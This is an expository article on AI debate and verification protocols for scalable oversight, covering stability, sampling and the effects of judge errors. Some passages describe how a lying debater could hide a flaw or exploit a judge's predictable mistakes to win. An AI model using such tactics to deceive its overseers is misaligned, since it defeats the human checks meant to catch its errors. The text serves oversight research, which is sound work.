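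Suppose Alice's argument has 100 steps, exactly one is false, and neither side knows which. Bob can say that each step is 99% likely to be true and that the conclusion is false. If Alice picks a step that turns out to be true, she gains very little, because Bob's probability was off by only one percentage point. If she hides the flaw again among 100 smaller steps, his error shrinks to about a hundredth of a point. Alice can no longer win with an argument whose flaw she can't find.

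A dishonest Bob could use the same trick against a true argument. If all 100 steps are true and the conclusion needs every one of them, he can again give each step a 99% chance of being true and say that exactly one is false. Alice knows he is wrong, but she can show only that each probability is off by one percentage point.

The researchers therefore guarantee an honest Alice a win only if her argument is stable. An argument has stability ρ if an error rate of ε in each step can make the conclusion wrong with probability at most ρ × ε. For the argument with 100 necessary steps, ρ is 100. If a conclusion instead depends on what most studies found, and two thirds of them support it, ρ is 4. To deny that conclusion completely, Bob has to be wrong by at least 25 percentage points about some study, which is a large enough error for Alice to expose.

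The first version of this work, from 2025, contained a mistake in its main theorem. That version defined stability by how the probability of each step changes given the others, and the proof did not hold. Chen, Li and Xun, who joined as authors, found the mistake and replaced the definition with the one above, which considers each step's probability separately. The corrected version appeared in July 2026.

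An honest Alice who knows the answer to every step in a stable argument can beat a Bob of any strength. An honest Bob, however, needs somewhat more computing effort than Alice, and the proof guarantees nothing if he has much less. The extra effort allowed for Bob in the proof grows very quickly with the number of steps Alice splits each claim into. One factor in it is about 4,000 for four steps, a billion for ten, and a 90-digit number for 99. Bob's effort can therefore fairly be called comparable to Alice's only if she splits her claims into a few parts at a time.

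Bob's strategy may also be hard to find. The proof shows that a suitable strategy exists by building it from the true answers, which nobody has in a real debate. Training would have to find the strategy some other way, and a different one may be needed for each way that Alice argues.

The rules reject true arguments when Alice can't find a stable version, even if she knows every step is correct. Many mathematical proofs are like this because one false step can ruin them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring computer-checked proofs for the mathematical parts of a debate and using probabilities for the rest. They assume the judge's final answer is correct, and they guarantee good results only on average over many questions, so any particular verdict may be wrong.

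### Rejecting arguments that hinge on too few steps

In October 2026, Li, Xun, Chen and Brown-Cohen proposed a simpler protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. Alice splits her claim into smaller ones and says which of them are true. Bob can then either show that it would take too few wrong answers to change her conclusion, in which case she loses at once, or pick one of the smaller claims at random for them to debate.

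In their main example, the judge will accept a claim if a majority of the published papers on it are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 meet this test. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 papers must be false examples. Bob picks one of the 66 at random and has a 17 in 66 chance, about 26%, of finding a false one. Whatever the number of papers, if Alice claims two thirds and there is no true majority, his chance is at least

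(2/3 − 1/2) / (2/3) = 1/4.

If Alice had claimed only 50 of the 99, a single false example would make her wrong, and Bob would have a 1 in 50 chance of picking it. He can reject that kind of argument without checking any papers.

In general, Bob gives each step a weight so that the weights add up to at least 1 in every group of steps that would change the conclusion if Alice were wrong about all of them. He uses the weights with the smallest total, which is called the fractional block sensitivity, and picks each step with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, her wrong answers form one of these groups, so his chance of picking a wrong answer is at least 1 divided by the total. For 66 papers out of 99, each of the 66 gets a weight of 1/17, so the total is 66/17, or about 3.9. The fractional block sensitivity is the same quantity as the stability ρ in prover-estimator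 debate.

Now suppose that the argument has three levels. Whether each paper is correct depends on 99 smaller claims, and each of those depends on 99 more, always with a sensitivity of at most 4. There are 99 × 99 × 99 = 970,299 final steps. If Bob picks a false claim at the first level, Alice has to defend it at the second, where he again has at least a 1 in 4 chance of picking a false one. The chance that he reaches a false final step is therefore at least

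1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/64.

A single debate is weak evidence because Alice may win 63 times out of 64 even if she is lying. She always wins if she is honest and knows the answers, so a win has a likelihood ratio of only 1.02. But the debaters can start again from the original claim, with Bob making new random choices. Over 293 runs, a lying Alice has a 99% chance of losing at least once. Winning all of them is at least 100 times as likely if her claim is true as if it is false. The judge checks at most 293 final steps instead of 970,299.

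Bob only has to understand the structure of Alice's argument well enough to calculate the weights. He doesn't need to know which of her answers are false, so an honest critic can be much weaker than the debater it is checking. It also means his method stays the same whatever Alice does, and works on each question rather than on average. An honest Alice has a harder job because she has to answer 99 smaller claims correctly at each level, or 297 in each run. If she is too weak to do that, she may lose while defending the truth.

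The protocol also rejects some true claims that Alice could defend perfectly. With a limit of 4 on sensitivity, she can rely on 66 papers out of 99 but not on 65. If only 60 papers really support the claim, which is still a clear majority, she has to find a different argument or lose. Raising the limit to 10 would let her rely on as few as 55, but Bob would then have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of catching a lie in each three-level run, and would need about 4,600 runs to be 99% sure of catching one. The protocol would save no work on an argument that needs all 99 steps at every level.

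Li and colleagues proved that no other protocol can do much better under the same assumptions. With three levels and a sensitivity (ρ) of 4 at each, any method that reaches the right verdict 99% of the time needs at least 63 human judgments in the worst case. This is true even if an honest Bob helps the judge and both can see the entire argument. In general, the number of human judgments their protocol needs and the minimum for any other protocol both grow in proportion to ρ raised to the power of the number of levels.

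This lower bound applies when human judgment is a black box, meaning the debaters and the judge can get answers to questions but can't use any knowledge of how people reach them. A protocol that beats this bound would have to use some pattern in human judgments or drop the black-box assumption in another way.

### Checking without an opponent

If a debate relies mostly on random checks, a second debater may not be necessary. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that real debaters may differ in ability and may both be untruthful. They designed protocols in which a single AI must prove to a checker that it carried out a procedure correctly, including the parts that depend on human judgment.

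If a procedure's result stays the same when up to 1% of the human judgments change, the AI can make the result wrong only by misreporting more than 1% of them. A checker who compares 299 randomly chosen answers with real human judgments will then find a false one with at least 95% probability. In some versions, the AI has to commit to its answers before it learns which ones the checker will examine, and the protocols also verify that it asked the right questions.

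This removes the skill gap, since there is no opponent. Unlike a consultant, the AI also gains nothing by being persuasive, because the checker compares answers rather than weighing arguments. But both sides must agree on the full procedure at the start, whereas debate lets Alice decide how to split her claim as she goes. The AI must also be able to carry out the procedure, so an honest but much weaker AI would fail.

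The protocols for human judgment work only when some wrong answers would not change the result. If the result depends on every answer being right, the checker has to verify them all. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier proof that no such method can work for every procedure. They suggest making procedures more robust by asking several people the same question, or asking it in different words, and using the majority answer. This protects against occasional mistakes but not against a mistake that most people make.

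### When the judge is wrong

The sampling protocol is particularly sensitive to the judge's mistakes, because the judge concludes that Alice is lying if she loses even once. Suppose the judge gets 1% of final steps wrong at random. Over 293 runs, an honest Alice would then lose at least once about 95% of the time. The judge would have to count her losses instead of relying on a single one. She would lose about 1% of runs if honest and at least 2.5% if lying, and distinguishing these rates with 95% reliability would take roughly 800 runs.

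More runs wouldn't help if the judge always made the same mistakes. If Alice could predict those mistakes, she could build an argument whose false steps the judge would accept, and Bob would lose even if he picked a false step every time. The proof gives him no remedy, because in it the judge's answers determine whether the final steps count as true.

A judge's wrong verdicts can also multiply the debaters' mistakes during training. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* constructs problems in which debaters learning from a perfect judge need to make no more than a fixed number of mistakes, say ten. If the judge gives some wrong verdicts, the debaters' mistakes can grow in proportion to ten times the number of those verdicts. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, each wrong label eventually adds only about one mistake. The paper also describes problems that two opposed debaters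 can't learn to solve, although cooperating debaters can. Training may therefore never find the honest side's winning strategy, even when one exists.
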